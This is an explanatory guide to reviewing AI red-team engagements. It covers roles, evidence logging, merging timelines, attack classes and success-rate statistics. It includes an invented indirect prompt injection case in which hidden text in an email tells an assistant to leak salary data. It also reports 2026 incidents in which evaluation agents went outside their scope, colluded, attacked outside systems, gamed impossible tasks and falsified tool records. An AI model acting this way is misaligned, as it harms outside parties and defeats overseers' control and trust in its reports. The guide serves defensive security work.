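# Retrospectives after AI security tests: what to review and how the results shape later testing

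## What is a retrospective in AI security testing?

AI red-teaming means attacking an AI system with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. A retrospective is the review that follows, in which the testers and the people who build and defend the system work out together what happened, why, and what should change. These changes can be to the system's defences or to the testing itself, such as which attacks to run again and how soon.

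An *engagement* is one test with an agreed scope, a start and an end. The *red team* is the group that attacks the system, sometimes with the help of software. The *blue team* detects attacks and responds to them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, both names come from American military war games in which blue teams fought enemy red teams. The *engineering team* builds the AI system and can change its model, prompts (the written instructions the model works from), tools and permissions. A *control* is anything used to prevent, detect or limit an attack, such as a filter or an alert. An *attack class* is a group of attacks that exploit the same weakness. A *finding* is a weakness that the engagement showed, with its evidence and consequences.

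A conventional security exercise often needs only the red and blue teams. An AI security exercise also needs the engineering team, because the weakness may be in how the model learned to treat text or in a tool it should never have been given, and the blue team can't fix either.

Not every AI red-team exercise has all three. In AI, "red teaming" often means something narrower than it does in computer security. Testers type prompts into a language model and try to make it produce output that its developer has forbidden. CSET, which held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024, reported that most exercises test a single model in isolation from the product around it. Such a test usually has no blue team, since there is no live system to watch, so testers can learn little about detection or response from its retrospective.

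### From scope to report

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides a red-teaming engagement into fifteen steps. In the early planning steps, managers decide to run the test, find funding and testers, and set the scope. They choose whether the red team will attack a development version, a staging copy (a realistic duplicate for testing) or the live system, and how much the testers may know beforehand about how the system works internally. They also agree on how to escalate urgent problems.

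The red team then works out which harms would matter most, writes attack scenarios that could lead to them, and tries these out, first with individual prompts and then against the whole system. As it works, it records the exact inputs and the system's outputs, and takes screenshots of any attacks that succeed. Afterwards, it asks the system's owners to close any temporary accounts and restore any defences they relaxed for the test.

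In the last group of steps, the red team uses the record to write a report that covers the route of each attack, its reasons for counting an attack as successful, and whether the system's operators noticed. The manager responsible for the system then writes a final report, which adds the likely damage to the business, and draws up a plan of improvements for management to approve. Later, someone checks that the fixes are in place and, if necessary, tests again.

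The Japan AI Safety Institute's fifteen-step sequence does not include a joint retrospective. The closest step is a review of the red team's report, in which the system's managers and other stakeholders check it for factual errors. It makes sense to hold a fuller discussion between that report and the improvement plan, when the evidence is ready but nobody has yet committed to a fix. Waiting longer risks losing what the red team's members remember but never wrote down, because the team disbands once management has approved the plan.

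The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, makes the discussion a separate step in its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025). This debrief comes after the written report and before retesting, and covers the techniques the attackers used, the weaknesses they exploited and the lessons. The guide's quick-start list gives little more detail than that. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published in October, divides an engagement into eight phases that end with reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the last phase in the draft: testers pair each confirmed exploit with a way to detect it, and add successful attacks to automated tests that run again whenever the software changes. People still have to decide what a good detection would look like and which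 attacks are worth keeping, and no single team knows enough to decide alone. For detailed procedures, one has to look outside AI, chiefly to the financial sector, whose rules for red-team tests prescribe how the two sides close an engagement together.

### Reports, briefings and incident reviews

A test report gives only the account of the red team, which knows what it sent and what came back but often can't tell why an alert didn't fire, or whether an analyst saw one and judged it harmless. NetSPI's *Part 3*, the third piece in a security-testing company's series on red-teaming, recommends that the blue team open the joint debrief with its own account. The report informs that discussion, and what the defenders add may show that parts of the report are wrong.

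Management briefings have a different purpose, which is to tell executives what the weaknesses could cost and what to fund. Executives rarely need the wording of a prompt. NetSPI runs separate sessions for senior leaders because their needs differ so much from those of technical staff. Separate meetings also help because people speak less freely about their own mistakes in front of whoever sets their budget.

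A retrospective most closely resembles the review of a real incident, and many of the same habits apply. After a real attack, though, the defenders have to infer the intruder's aims from traces, and they may never learn about the attempts that failed. After a test, they can ask the red team why it gave up on one approach and switched to another, and the red team can repeat an attack while the blue team watches its screens. But a test can't prove that a system is safe. The red team has limited time and people, and the Japan AI Safety Institute warns that the failure of every attack in a test does not mean that real attackers will fail.

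### Where the practice comes from

Before the 1970s, the US Army gave soldiers feedback on training battles through a "performance critique". An umpire judged who had won an assault from factors such as the attackers' numbers, speed and noise, then lectured the soldiers on their errors. According to *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999), the verdicts lacked credibility and the soldiers resented them.

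Soldiers could discuss an exercise more usefully once they had better records of it. From 1973 the Army trained small infantry units with telescopes on their rifles and numbers on their helmets. To "shoot" an opponent, a soldier read the number through the telescope, fired a blank and reported the number to a controller, who told the other side's controller to declare the casualty. The method was crude, but it replaced an umpire's impression with evidence both sides could check. In early trials of such systems, soldiers began to gather of their own accord to piece together what had happened. Army researchers built on this in the mid-1970s to create the after-action review. They also drew on the group interviews that the historian S. L. A. Marshall held with soldiers straight after combat in the Second World War.

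In an after-action review, a unit examines what happened, why it happened, and how it can do better. A trainer from outside the unit normally leads the review, asking questions and letting the soldiers draw the conclusions. The Army still uses the method and expects follow-up after the meeting. The U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025) announced its current guidance, which has a chapter on follow-up and includes immediate retraining and revised operating procedures among the possible actions.

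The word *retrospective* comes from software development. Agile teams break a project into short cycles of work, and at the end of a cycle they discuss how it went and what to do differently in the next one. Software companies also developed the blameless post-mortem, a review of a failure that aims to learn from it rather than find a culprit. Etsy's *Blameless problem solving* describes how employees of the online marketplace build a timeline together after a significant incident, draw lessons from it and recommend changes. By 2014, when InfoQ published *Blameless Post-Mortems*, Chef and GitHub were also holding such reviews.

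Avoiding blame is practical because people who expect punishment leave out details that everyone else needs. NetSPI, which sells red-team tests, reports that blue teams "clam up" afterwards out of fear, poor coordination or leftover hostility, and the red team then cannot judge whether detection worked. NetSPI is reporting from experience, not measurement. Researchers have gathered evidence in other fields on whether debriefs improve later performance.

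### What AI changes

An AI system is still an information system, as the Japan AI Safety Institute points out, and it can have ordinary flaws, such as a plug-in with a known vulnerability or one with far more privileges than it needs. An ordinary security review is enough for those flaws, but not for problems with the model itself.

A language model's output depends partly on chance, so the same attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next. If an attack succeeds one time in twenty, a red team that tries it ten times has about a 60 percent chance of seeing it fail every time, and may well rule it out. The Japan AI Safety Institute therefore advises testers to set clear criteria for success and match the number of attempts to them. OWASP raises a harder problem, which is how to tell the effect of an attack from the model's ordinary errors when the model behaves correctly only a little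 over 90 percent of the time anyway. In a retrospective, reviewers therefore have to measure carefully how often an attack worked and under what conditions, rather than just record whether it worked.

The system under test also keeps changing. Engineers edit prompts or connect new tools, and the documents that the model consults grow from week to week. Many organisations use a model through another company's service, so the model itself may change without any action on their part. CSET calls red-team results a "snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions". If an attack that worked in March fails in June, the fix may have worked, or the supplier may have replaced the model in April and the fix did nothing. The people at the retrospective can't tell which unless the testers recorded the versions they tested in both engagements.

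A typical AI system also has overlapping controls, which may include filtering the model's inputs, training it to resist manipulation and filtering its outputs. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends combining such measures because none of them reliably stops an attack. Conventional security layers its defences too, but a trained model, unlike a firewall rule, doesn't always respond the same way to the same input. With several unpredictable layers, a harmless outcome reveals very little about which ones work. Every layer might have stopped the attack, or the first two might have failed and the third blocked it by chance. A control's weakness can go unnoticed for years if a stronger control in front of it catches everything.

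Repairing a model also differs from repairing ordinary software. When a programmer corrects a faulty line of code, the exploit that depended on it normally stops working for good. Retraining a model makes the unwanted response less likely, perhaps much less likely, but a reworded version of the attack may still get through. CSET suggests comparing versions of a model by counting how many characters or words separate the prompts that defeat each one's safeguards. This treats resistance as a matter of degree, and a retrospective should do the same. Since "fixed" is rarely accurate for a retrained model, it is better to write "succeeded in 30 percent of attempts before and 2 percent after," which lets people debate whether 2 percent is acceptable.

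### An invented example: the email assistant

An imaginary company gives its staff an AI assistant for email. The assistant reads incoming messages and their attachments, summarises them, searches the mailbox, and can draft and send replies. Acting on what it reads makes the assistant useful but also dangerous, since anyone can send it a message.

The company worries most about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions for the AI in material that it will process for someone else. For example, an email might look like a supplier's invoice but contain, in white text on a white background, an order to find recent messages about salaries and forward them to an outside address. The employee would see only the invoice, but the model would receive the hidden order in the same stream of text as the company's own instructions.

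The invented company has put four controls in the way:

- An input filter scans each incoming message and holds back those that seem to contain instructions for an AI.
- The engineering team has trained the model to ignore hidden instructions in the messages it reads.
- A permission limit on the tools stops the assistant from sending anything outside the company unless the employee approves it.
- Alerts notify the blue team when the assistant attempts something unusual, such as a search for salary data followed at once by an outgoing message.

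The company now hires a red team to spend two weeks attacking a staging copy of the assistant that contains made-up mailboxes. Afterwards, the red, blue and engineering teams hold a retrospective to answer three questions.

The teams need to establish which attack classes reached their goal, how often, and how far each one got. Hidden text in an email and hidden text in an attachment belong to the same class if the same weakness lets both in; otherwise, they belong to different classes.

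People tend to skip the question of which defenses held. NetSPI considers it bad practice to look only at successful breaches and ignore partial detections. Suppose that no salary data leaves the invented company's mailboxes. The filter may have caught every malicious email, or the model may have read the emails and not followed their instructions. Or the assistant may have followed them every time, and only the permission limit prevented a leak. In that case, one hurried click on "approve" could still release the data.

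The answer to *What changes next?* includes the change, the person who will make it and the test that will show whether it worked. For example, if the engineering team decides to retrain the model, the red team should hand over the emails that fooled the old version and the number of times it tried each one, so that the new version faces the same attacks under the same conditions.

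## How do attackers and defenders reconstruct the test together?

The most detailed model is a European financial regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs threat-led penetration tests. In these tests, a red team imitates the criminals or state hackers most likely to target a firm and attacks its live systems without warning its defenders. The rules apply to systemically important banks, the largest payment firms, trading venues and insurers, and the institutions that clear and settle trades, unless a supervising authority decides that a particular firm's risks don't justify a test. They aren't specific to AI, and the maker of an email assistant doesn't have to follow them, but an AI team can copy most of the procedure they set out for who tells whom what, in which order and by when.

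### Who takes part, and by when

A few senior employees who know about the test, called the *control team*, run it from inside the firm. The supervising authority assigns a *test manager*, who follows every stage, and an outside company researches the firm's likely attackers so that the red team can imitate them. The attacks last at least twelve weeks, and the blue team learns of the test only after they stop. An AI company should also include its engineering team, which has no separate role in the financial rules.

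The red team then has four weeks to deliver its report. Within ten weeks of the end of the attacks, the blue team must deliver its own report, and the two teams must replay the attacks together. The same ten-week limit applies to *purple teaming*, in which attackers and defenders openly cooperate to try attacks and improve the defences. Afterwards, all participants give each other feedback on how the test went. Once the authority has confirmed that both reports are complete, the firm has eight weeks to submit a summary of the findings and a remediation plan. For each finding, the plan gives the root cause, the proposed fix and its priority, an expected completion date, the staff responsible and the risk of doing nothing.

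If the red team uses its full four weeks, only six of the ten remain for everything else, and the European Commission wants everyone to have both reports before the replay. But ten weeks is a long time for an AI system, because the supplier may replace the model before the teams meet. After a two-week test of the invented email assistant, it would make sense to keep the same order and shorten the intervals. The red team could report within three days and the blue team by the end of that week, and the replay could follow early the next week.

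### Preserving the evidence

The *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) is part of the European Central Bank's framework for such tests, on which the Commission modelled its regulation. It tells testers to back up what they report with evidence such as time-stamped logs and screenshots, and to list any tools they may have left behind on the firm's systems. That is often enough to reconstruct a conventional attack, but usually not an attack on an AI system, because the result depends on things that a screenshot of a conversation doesn't show.

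The table adapts the evidence list to AI. The engineering team should turn on most of this logging before the test starts, because nobody can recover a filter decision that the software didn't store.

| Record | What the teams can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Attack the same model again. |
| System prompt and tool permissions, with version numbers | Tell whether the model broke an instruction or never had one. |
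| Sampling settings, which control how much chance enters the choice of each word | Compare success rates, since more or less randomness can change how often an attack works. |
| Full conversations, including failed attempts | Replay an attack that took several messages to build up, or work out how often it succeeded. |
| Retrieved documents, exactly as the model received them | Replay an indirect prompt injection at all, because the attack was inside the document. |
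| Tool calls, with their inputs and results | Separate what the assistant did from what its reply claimed it had done. |
| Filter decisions, with scores and thresholds | Tell whether a filter misjudged the attack or never received it. |
| Alerts, and what analysts did about them | Tell an alert that never fired from one that an analyst dismissed. |

"Replay" can mean reading back a recorded attack or running it again. To read it back, the teams mostly need the lower half of the table. To run it again, they need everything in the table except the old filter decisions and alerts, though they still want those for comparison.

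A test record should describe the instructions and software around a model as carefully as the model itself. OpenAI measured their effect after an incident in July 2026, in which its agents attacked systems outside their assigned task. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to do this could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the prompts and software of OpenAI's commercial products instead of the lighter set-up the company used to test research models. A log that gave only the model's name would omit this difference.

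These records contain working attacks and sometimes personal data. The ECB has testers register every copy of their report, restrict access to it and use a code name for the firm throughout. An AI company should also store its logs where the system under test can't alter them.

### Exchanging reports and merging timelines

The red team reports first. It describes the routes that failed as well as those that worked, any departure from the plan, and any help the control team gave when the attackers got stuck. If the red team left out that help, the blue team might look for a break-in when the control team had in fact handed over a password. The ECB also asks how skilled an attacker needed to be. A red team that set out to imitate a state's hackers may conclude that someone with moderate skill and ready-made tools would also have got in.

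The blue team then sets its own actions alongside the attackers' timeline. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) asks which control detected each step, what people did next, and how far they followed their normal procedures. For undetected steps, it suggests searching every log systematically, because an attack may have left traces in a system that wasn't connected to the monitoring. A missing log, a log that triggered no alert and an alert that an analyst misread all appear as "not detected" in the red team's report, but each needs a different fix.

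For an AI system, the engineering team's records form a third column. Suppose that in the invented test, the red team recorded sending a fake invoice at 14:02 and counted the attempt as a failure because it received no salary data. The blue team recorded an alert at 14:06 about an odd mailbox search, and an analyst closed the alert as harmless at 14:40. The engineering logs show that the filter let the invoice through and that the assistant obeyed the hidden order and prepared a message to an outside address. The permission limit then held the message for the employee's approval. None of the three records is wrong, but only the merged timeline shows that the attack was one click from succeeding and that a defender had half an hour to notice it.

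Small faults in the records can spoil the merge. The teams should set all their clocks to the same time zone and give every attempt a number that appears in all three sets of logs. Otherwise, when a test involves a few hundred near-identical emails, they may match an alert to the wrong attack.

This order partly conflicts with NetSPI's advice that the blue team should speak first. Defenders who have read the attackers' report may sincerely remember noticing more than they did. After a secret test, though, they need the report to tell which of thousands of events belonged to the test. A reasonable compromise is for the blue team to freeze its tickets and write down what it remembers before opening the report. It can then speak first at the meeting, using notes that the report hasn't influenced.

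### Replaying the attacks

At the replay, both teams go through the attacks and responses in order. The attacker explains their goal and why they chose that approach, the engineers show what the system did, and the defenders describe what appeared on their screens. They then discuss what each side believed at the time. This can reveal, for example, that an attacker gave up on a promising route because of an error message unrelated to security, when the defenders would otherwise have credited their filter.

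The European Commission makes the blue team and the testers responsible for the replay but doesn't say who should chair it. The control team is the obvious choice, since it manages the test and has seen both reports. A small AI company without a control team can ask someone who neither attacked the system nor built it, much as the US Army brings in a trainer from outside the unit. The chair needs enough technical knowledge to notice when an explanation skips a step.

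For an AI system, the logs are better evidence of what happened during the test than a live demonstration alone, because an attack that works only occasionally will probably fail when demonstrated. Attackers and defenders can then rerun the attack in batches to estimate how often it would succeed again.

### Trying the open questions together

The replay usually leaves some questions that the teams can't answer from the logs, and they take these up in the purple teaming exercise. Under the EU rules, the blue team and the testers choose the topics together, from the weaknesses they found and anything they had no chance to test. The blue team's report must include a list of proposals.

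The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) offers several ways to run the exercise. In a tabletop discussion, people talk through an alternative attack without touching the systems, so managers and other non-technical staff can join in. The teams can also repeat attacks on the live systems, or try new variations there. Live work takes more preparation but teaches the defenders more. The guidance suggests going back to steps of these kinds:

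- The attack left nothing in the blue team's logs.
- The logs recorded it, but nobody detected it.
- An alert fired, and the defenders misjudged it.
- The defenders responded, but the response didn't work.
- The response closed the route, but the attackers reached their goal anyway.

In the invented test, the dismissed alert is an obvious candidate for a replay. The red team could send the fake invoice again while the analyst watches and explains which details made the first alert look harmless. The blue team could then add the missing detail to the alert and ask for another attempt. The teams might also try calendar invitations, if the assistant reads them and the two-week test didn't leave time for them. When there are too many questions to test, it seems best to start with those whose answers would change the choice of fix.

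The two teams don't automatically cooperate. The ECB warns that the blue team may find it hard to drop its defensive attitude just after the attacks end, particularly if nobody has made clear what it should do next. This is understandable, because the defenders have just learned that the attackers were hired, that some of their own managers knew about the test, and that a report on their performance is coming.

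Much of the ECB's advice aims to ease that change. The control team should explain everyone's role and keep talking to the blue team. The red team should set the example by explaining its tactics fully and acknowledging what the defenders did well before turning to what they missed. The exercise should follow the replay closely, while people still remember the details. Plain language and regular checks that each side has understood the other also help. Misunderstandings are probably more common in an AI test, since a security analyst may never have heard of sampling settings and a machine-learning engineer may not know how analysts sort alerts. The ECB's advice rests on the experience of people who have run many financial-sector tests, and the ECB offers no measurements to support it.

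### Agreeing the findings

The blue team can accept a finding, accept part of it, add to it or reject it. If it rejects one, the ECB expects it to give reasons and discuss them with the red team at the replay. The blue team may also accept a finding but decline the recommended fix, for example because another test had already revealed the problem and a repair is under way, or because the fix would break something the red team doesn't know about. It helps to discuss the finding and the fix separately, because people who dislike a fix are tempted to dispute the facts behind it.

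Both reports also propose root causes. The red team knows the system only from outside, so the causes it proposes are provisional, and the other teams can correct them during the replay.

The EU procedure doesn't assign anyone to rule on disputed findings. The control team makes the decisions needed to run the test, the test manager advises and can invalidate a test that broke the framework's rules, and the authority approves the final summary. An AI team should decide before the meeting who will rule on disputes. Many factual disputes are easy to settle by running the attack another fifty times under the recorded conditions. If that isn't possible, the report can give both versions with the evidence for each. Whoever is responsible for the system's risks should decide disputes about seriousness, because the red team has some interest in making its findings sound grave and the engineering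 team has the opposite interest.

### A short agenda for a small team

Three people who have spent an afternoon attacking a chatbot don't need ten weeks of reports. One format that they can borrow is "rose, bud, thorn", which design students and agile software teams use to review their work. A rose is something that worked, a thorn is something that failed or caused trouble, and a bud is something unfinished that looks promising. With the merged timeline on the screen, a meeting might take 45 minutes:

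1. Everyone writes down what they noticed, alone and without sorting it (10 minutes).
2. The group sorts the notes into roses, buds and thorns, and checks doubtful ones against the logs (15 minutes).
3. The group picks the buds worth another attempt and, if possible, tries one on the spot (10 minutes).
4. Each thorn and each chosen bud gets an action, a name and a date (10 minutes).

Having people write alone first keeps the most senior or most talkative person from setting the list. The team also has to agree on whose point of view to use, because a successful attack is a rose to the attacker and a thorn to the defender. For a joint review, the defender's view is more useful. In the invented test, the permission limit would be a rose and the dismissed alert a thorn. A bud might be a filter score that increased slightly for every malicious email but never reached the threshold.

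The format helps get people talking but doesn't establish facts, so a team that skips the timeline will end up sorting its impressions.

### Reviewing the test itself

After the replay and the purple teaming, the EU procedure calls for the control team, blue team, testers and threat researchers to tell each other which parts of the process went well and which they could improve. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 suggest that AI testers should treat this feedback as much more than a courtesy.

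In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software weaknesses when agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test differed from a usual red-team engagement because the AI was the attacker and nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a target. But like any red-team exercise, it had a scope and an environment meant to contain it, and the agents went outside both.

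METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside review of what the agents did. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents left for one another. They also spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers.

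The task instructions limited each agent to one specified weakness in one program. According to METR, agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway, because they expected it to help them cheat and were inclined to help their peers. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared internal service, and about 700 took part in the attack.

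The test's design was part of the cause. Its creators estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the permitted way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI's report also covers people's decisions. On June 27, responders traced a security alert to the evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. On July 5, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service. They closed that weakness, and testing resumed on July 7. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different weakness. An internal team had seen an agent using the improvised message board in May, but the leaders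 responsible for incident response still hadn't grasped its significance in early July. OpenAI now plans to specify who can pause a test and who can approve a restart. It also wants staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

The second case came from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took actions against real people or organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so they didn't escape from anything, and it hadn't explicitly told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, although agents overstepped in some correctly configured runs too. AISI stopped all the runs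 within an hour of the alert. It now requires a positive reason for granting internet access, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

METR's work also shows how incomplete evidence can make such a review difficult. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the reviewers had to estimate them. OpenAI had cut off access to the main model after the incident, so they couldn't question it or rerun anything with it. Most transcripts lacked some activity, and about 7 percent contained tool records that agents had falsified in small experiments. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts to falsify records it observed had affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the two were describing different records.

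The reviewers first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. They substantially revised their report after receiving a much broader set. This set was far too large to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it, running on one of the two models involved in the incident. Those agents made mistakes that the reviewers didn't catch for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Any team that has a model summarise its test logs should check a sample by hand.

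Outside reviewers also work within limits. In METR's review, OpenAI set the period covered and could remove confidential information, and the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. METR took no payment and reported that, except where noted, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. METR acknowledges in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* that a fuller inquiry into causes could take weeks or months. A narrower inquiry can establish the basic facts sooner.

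Most companies won't need anything on that scale. For the invented email assistant, someone who didn't plan the test could spend a day comparing the agreed scope with the logs. They would check whether any fake invoice reached a real mailbox, whether the staging copy could send messages to the outside world, and whether the people on duty knew who was allowed to stop the test.

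## Which attack classes worked?

Once the teams agree on what happened in each attempt, they can sort the attempts into attack classes and decide how well the system resisted each class. Both steps need care because the same log can produce very different success rates, depending on how the teams define the classes and what counts as success.

In the invented test of the email assistant, the red team completed two sets of 200 attempts. In one set, it hid instructions in emails, such as the fake invoice, and 12 attempts (6 percent) succeeded. The red team counted a success only when made-up salary data reached its outside address, so a volunteer playing the employee must have approved the message each time. In the other set, testers logged in as ordinary employees and asked the assistant directly for colleagues' private data, and no attempts succeeded. The red team also planned to plant malicious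 text in the shared documents that the assistant searches for background when drafting replies, but it ran out of time before making any attempts.

### Sorting attempts into classes

A team can borrow its attack classes from a public catalogue such as *ATLAS* (2026), maintained by MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation. *ATLAS* sorts attacks on AI systems under sixteen *tactics*, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as gaining access or stealing data. Under these tactics, it lists many *techniques* for achieving those aims.

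OWASP's lists are much shorter, with ten risks each. OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its list for applications built on language models in August. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced a companion list in December 2025 for *agents*, AI systems that plan and act through tools. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide to the new edition by the security company Invicti, the language-model list is for a model used as a component of an application, and the agent list is for a model that acts. The email assistant can search a mailbox and send messages, so its owners need both.

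Here is one reasonable way to place the three invented classes. "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the model's input. "Vector and embedding weaknesses" are flaws in the index used to find those documents.

| Class in the invented test | ATLAS technique | Language-model list | Agent list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in emails | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
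| Direct requests for private data | LLM data leakage | Sensitive information disclosure | Identity and privilege abuse (a loose fit) |
| Poisoned shared documents | RAG poisoning | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Agent goal hijack, or memory and context poisoning |

A broad attack class can hide gaps in testing. Microsoft describes agent goal hijack as redirecting an agent through "injected instructions or poisoned content". A team that reports by the agent list could mark this risk as tested based on its 200 emails, even though nobody had tried an attack through a shared document. MITRE lists the two attacks separately, so a team that uses its catalogue is more likely to notice the omission.

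Merging classes also changes the rates. MITRE files direct and indirect injection under one parent technique. If the invented company treated its direct requests as direct injections and reported only the parent, it would have 12 successes in 400 attempts, and the rate would halve to 3 percent with no change to the assistant. Splitting a class can raise the rate for part of it. If 50 of the 200 emails carried their hidden orders in an attachment, and all 12 successes came from those 50, the rate would be 24 percent for attachments and zero for message text. The engineering team would then know to investigate how the assistant handles attachments.

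It's safer to decide how to group the attempts before seeing the results. Someone who divides 200 attempts by sender, length, language and time of day will probably find some small group with an alarming success rate by chance. A pattern found this way is a good reason to run more attempts, but it isn't a finding yet.

One attack can also match several entries. In the fake invoice, the white text on a white background is prompt obfuscation, the mailbox search is tool invocation and the leak of salary data is data leakage. MITRE lists each as a technique. The language-model list mixes ways in, such as prompt injection, with consequences, such as sensitive information disclosure. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* notes that the guidance stresses how much the risks overlap. A team that counted the invoice under every matching heading would count one success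 three or four times. It works better to put each attempt in one class, based on the weakness that let it in, and to record the later steps as labels.

The order of OWASP's list shouldn't decide how a team reads its own results either. Practitioners' votes carry three quarters of the weight in the 2026 ranking, and a collection of 7,714 incidents carries the rest, according to Invicti. Prompt injection came first, but it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP says fewer clean exploits reach public databases because teams work hard to defend against injection. That is plausible, but the counts would also be low if victims didn't notice injections or didn't report them. A team can use public incidents to get ideas for what to test, but not to learn how its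 own assistant behaves.

### Four possible outcomes

For each class, the retrospective should record whether the attack succeeded, partly succeeded, failed after an adequate trial, or never had an adequate trial.

A partial success gets past some of the defences but falls short of the goal. For example, only the approval step stopped the invoice from 14:02, and the red team left it out of its count of 12. Researchers sometimes count partial successes as successes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compares tools for judging attacks, did this when it reduced people's labels of failed, partially successful and successful to two categories. If another 30 of the invented emails had reached the approval screen, the company's rate would be 6 percent by its own rule and 21 percent by the paper's. Both figures are useful, and a report can give both counts.

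It is harder to tell whether an attack class really failed or was only tested weakly. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an experiment with an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The strongest attack from an existing public test suite hijacked the agent in 11 percent of cases. Red-teamers then developed new attacks against that particular model, using some of the tasks in a simulated workplace, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings. The model is old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. But a team that had stopped at the public suite would have concluded that the agent resisted most hijacking, when it had only resisted attacks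 that its developers could have anticipated.

The team should therefore check how the testers made the 200 failed requests for private data. If they sent the same polite question 200 times, the class hasn't had an adequate trial. "Failed after an adequate trial" would be fair if they had also posed as payroll staff, asked for departmental totals from which they could work out one person's pay, spread a request over several messages, and changed their approach after seeing how the assistant refused. The team should also check the logs to confirm that the attempts reached the assistant. If a mail server rejected 40 of the fake invoices because the testers misconfigured the sending address, the team should remove those 40 from the count.

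Before the test, the teams can define adequate testing by agreeing on a minimum number of distinct approaches per class and on how much time the red team will spend adapting them. The number of attempts isn't enough by itself. If they don't agree beforehand, the definition may drift towards whatever the red team had time to do.

The testers made no attempts with shared documents, so that class has no success rate, and its blank cell in the results table must not become a zero when somebody copies it into a slide. The test covered two of the three planned classes. This slightly overstates coverage, because it counts only classes that somebody thought of. The agent list from Sotiropoulos and colleagues suggests another candidate, *human-agent trust exploitation*, in which an agent's confident, polished explanation leads a person to approve something harmful. That class should be in the plan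 for an assistant whose last defence is an approval click.

### How certain is 6 percent?

The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts, under stated conditions. The hypothetical company wants to know how often such emails would succeed in the long run, but 200 attempts give only an estimate, because another 200 might produce 8 successes or 17.

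A *95 percent confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a method that, over many repeated tests, produces a range containing the true rate about 95 percent of the time. The Wilson interval suits low rates. If p is the observed rate, n the number of attempts and z is 1.96 (the value for 95 percent), its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 12 successes in 200, a rate of 6 percent, the interval runs from about 3.5 to 10.2 percent. Its midpoint is 6.8 percent, with a margin of 3.4 percentage points either way, and is higher than the observed rate because a rate can't fall below zero and has more room for error above.

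The simpler formula in many introductory textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails for the direct requests. With no successes in 200 attempts, it gives a margin of zero, which would mean that the attack could never work. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be before 200 failures in a row became surprising. At a rate of 1.5 percent, the chance of 200 straight failures is 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the result is compatible with a rate of up to about 1.5 percent. This is a one-sided limit; the Wilson interval, which allows for error in both directions, ends at 1.9 percent. At 1.5 percent, an attacker who could ask a thousand times would expect about 15 answers.

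These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is seldom true of red-team attempts. Suppose the red team wrote ten different emails and sent each one 20 times. If all 12 successes came from a single email, that email worked 60 percent of the time and the other nine never did. The team would then have good evidence about those ten emails but rather little about a new one written by a real attacker, so the interval from 3.5 to 10.2 percent would be much too narrow as a forecast. The report should give the number of distinct attacks next to the number of attempts.

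### When two rates can be compared

People usually use attack success rates to judge whether the assistant is safer than it was in the spring, or which of two attack classes is more dangerous. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons of these rates often fail to support such conclusions. They draw a parallel with medicine, where nobody would accept that a new treatment is better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

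A comparison of two rates must meet two conditions to be meaningful. *Conceptual coherence* means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing, which isn't true of a two-year survival rate and a three-year one. *Measurement validity* means that each rate measures the quantity it is supposed to measure. A larger sample narrows the uncertainty interval but can't fix a failure of either condition.

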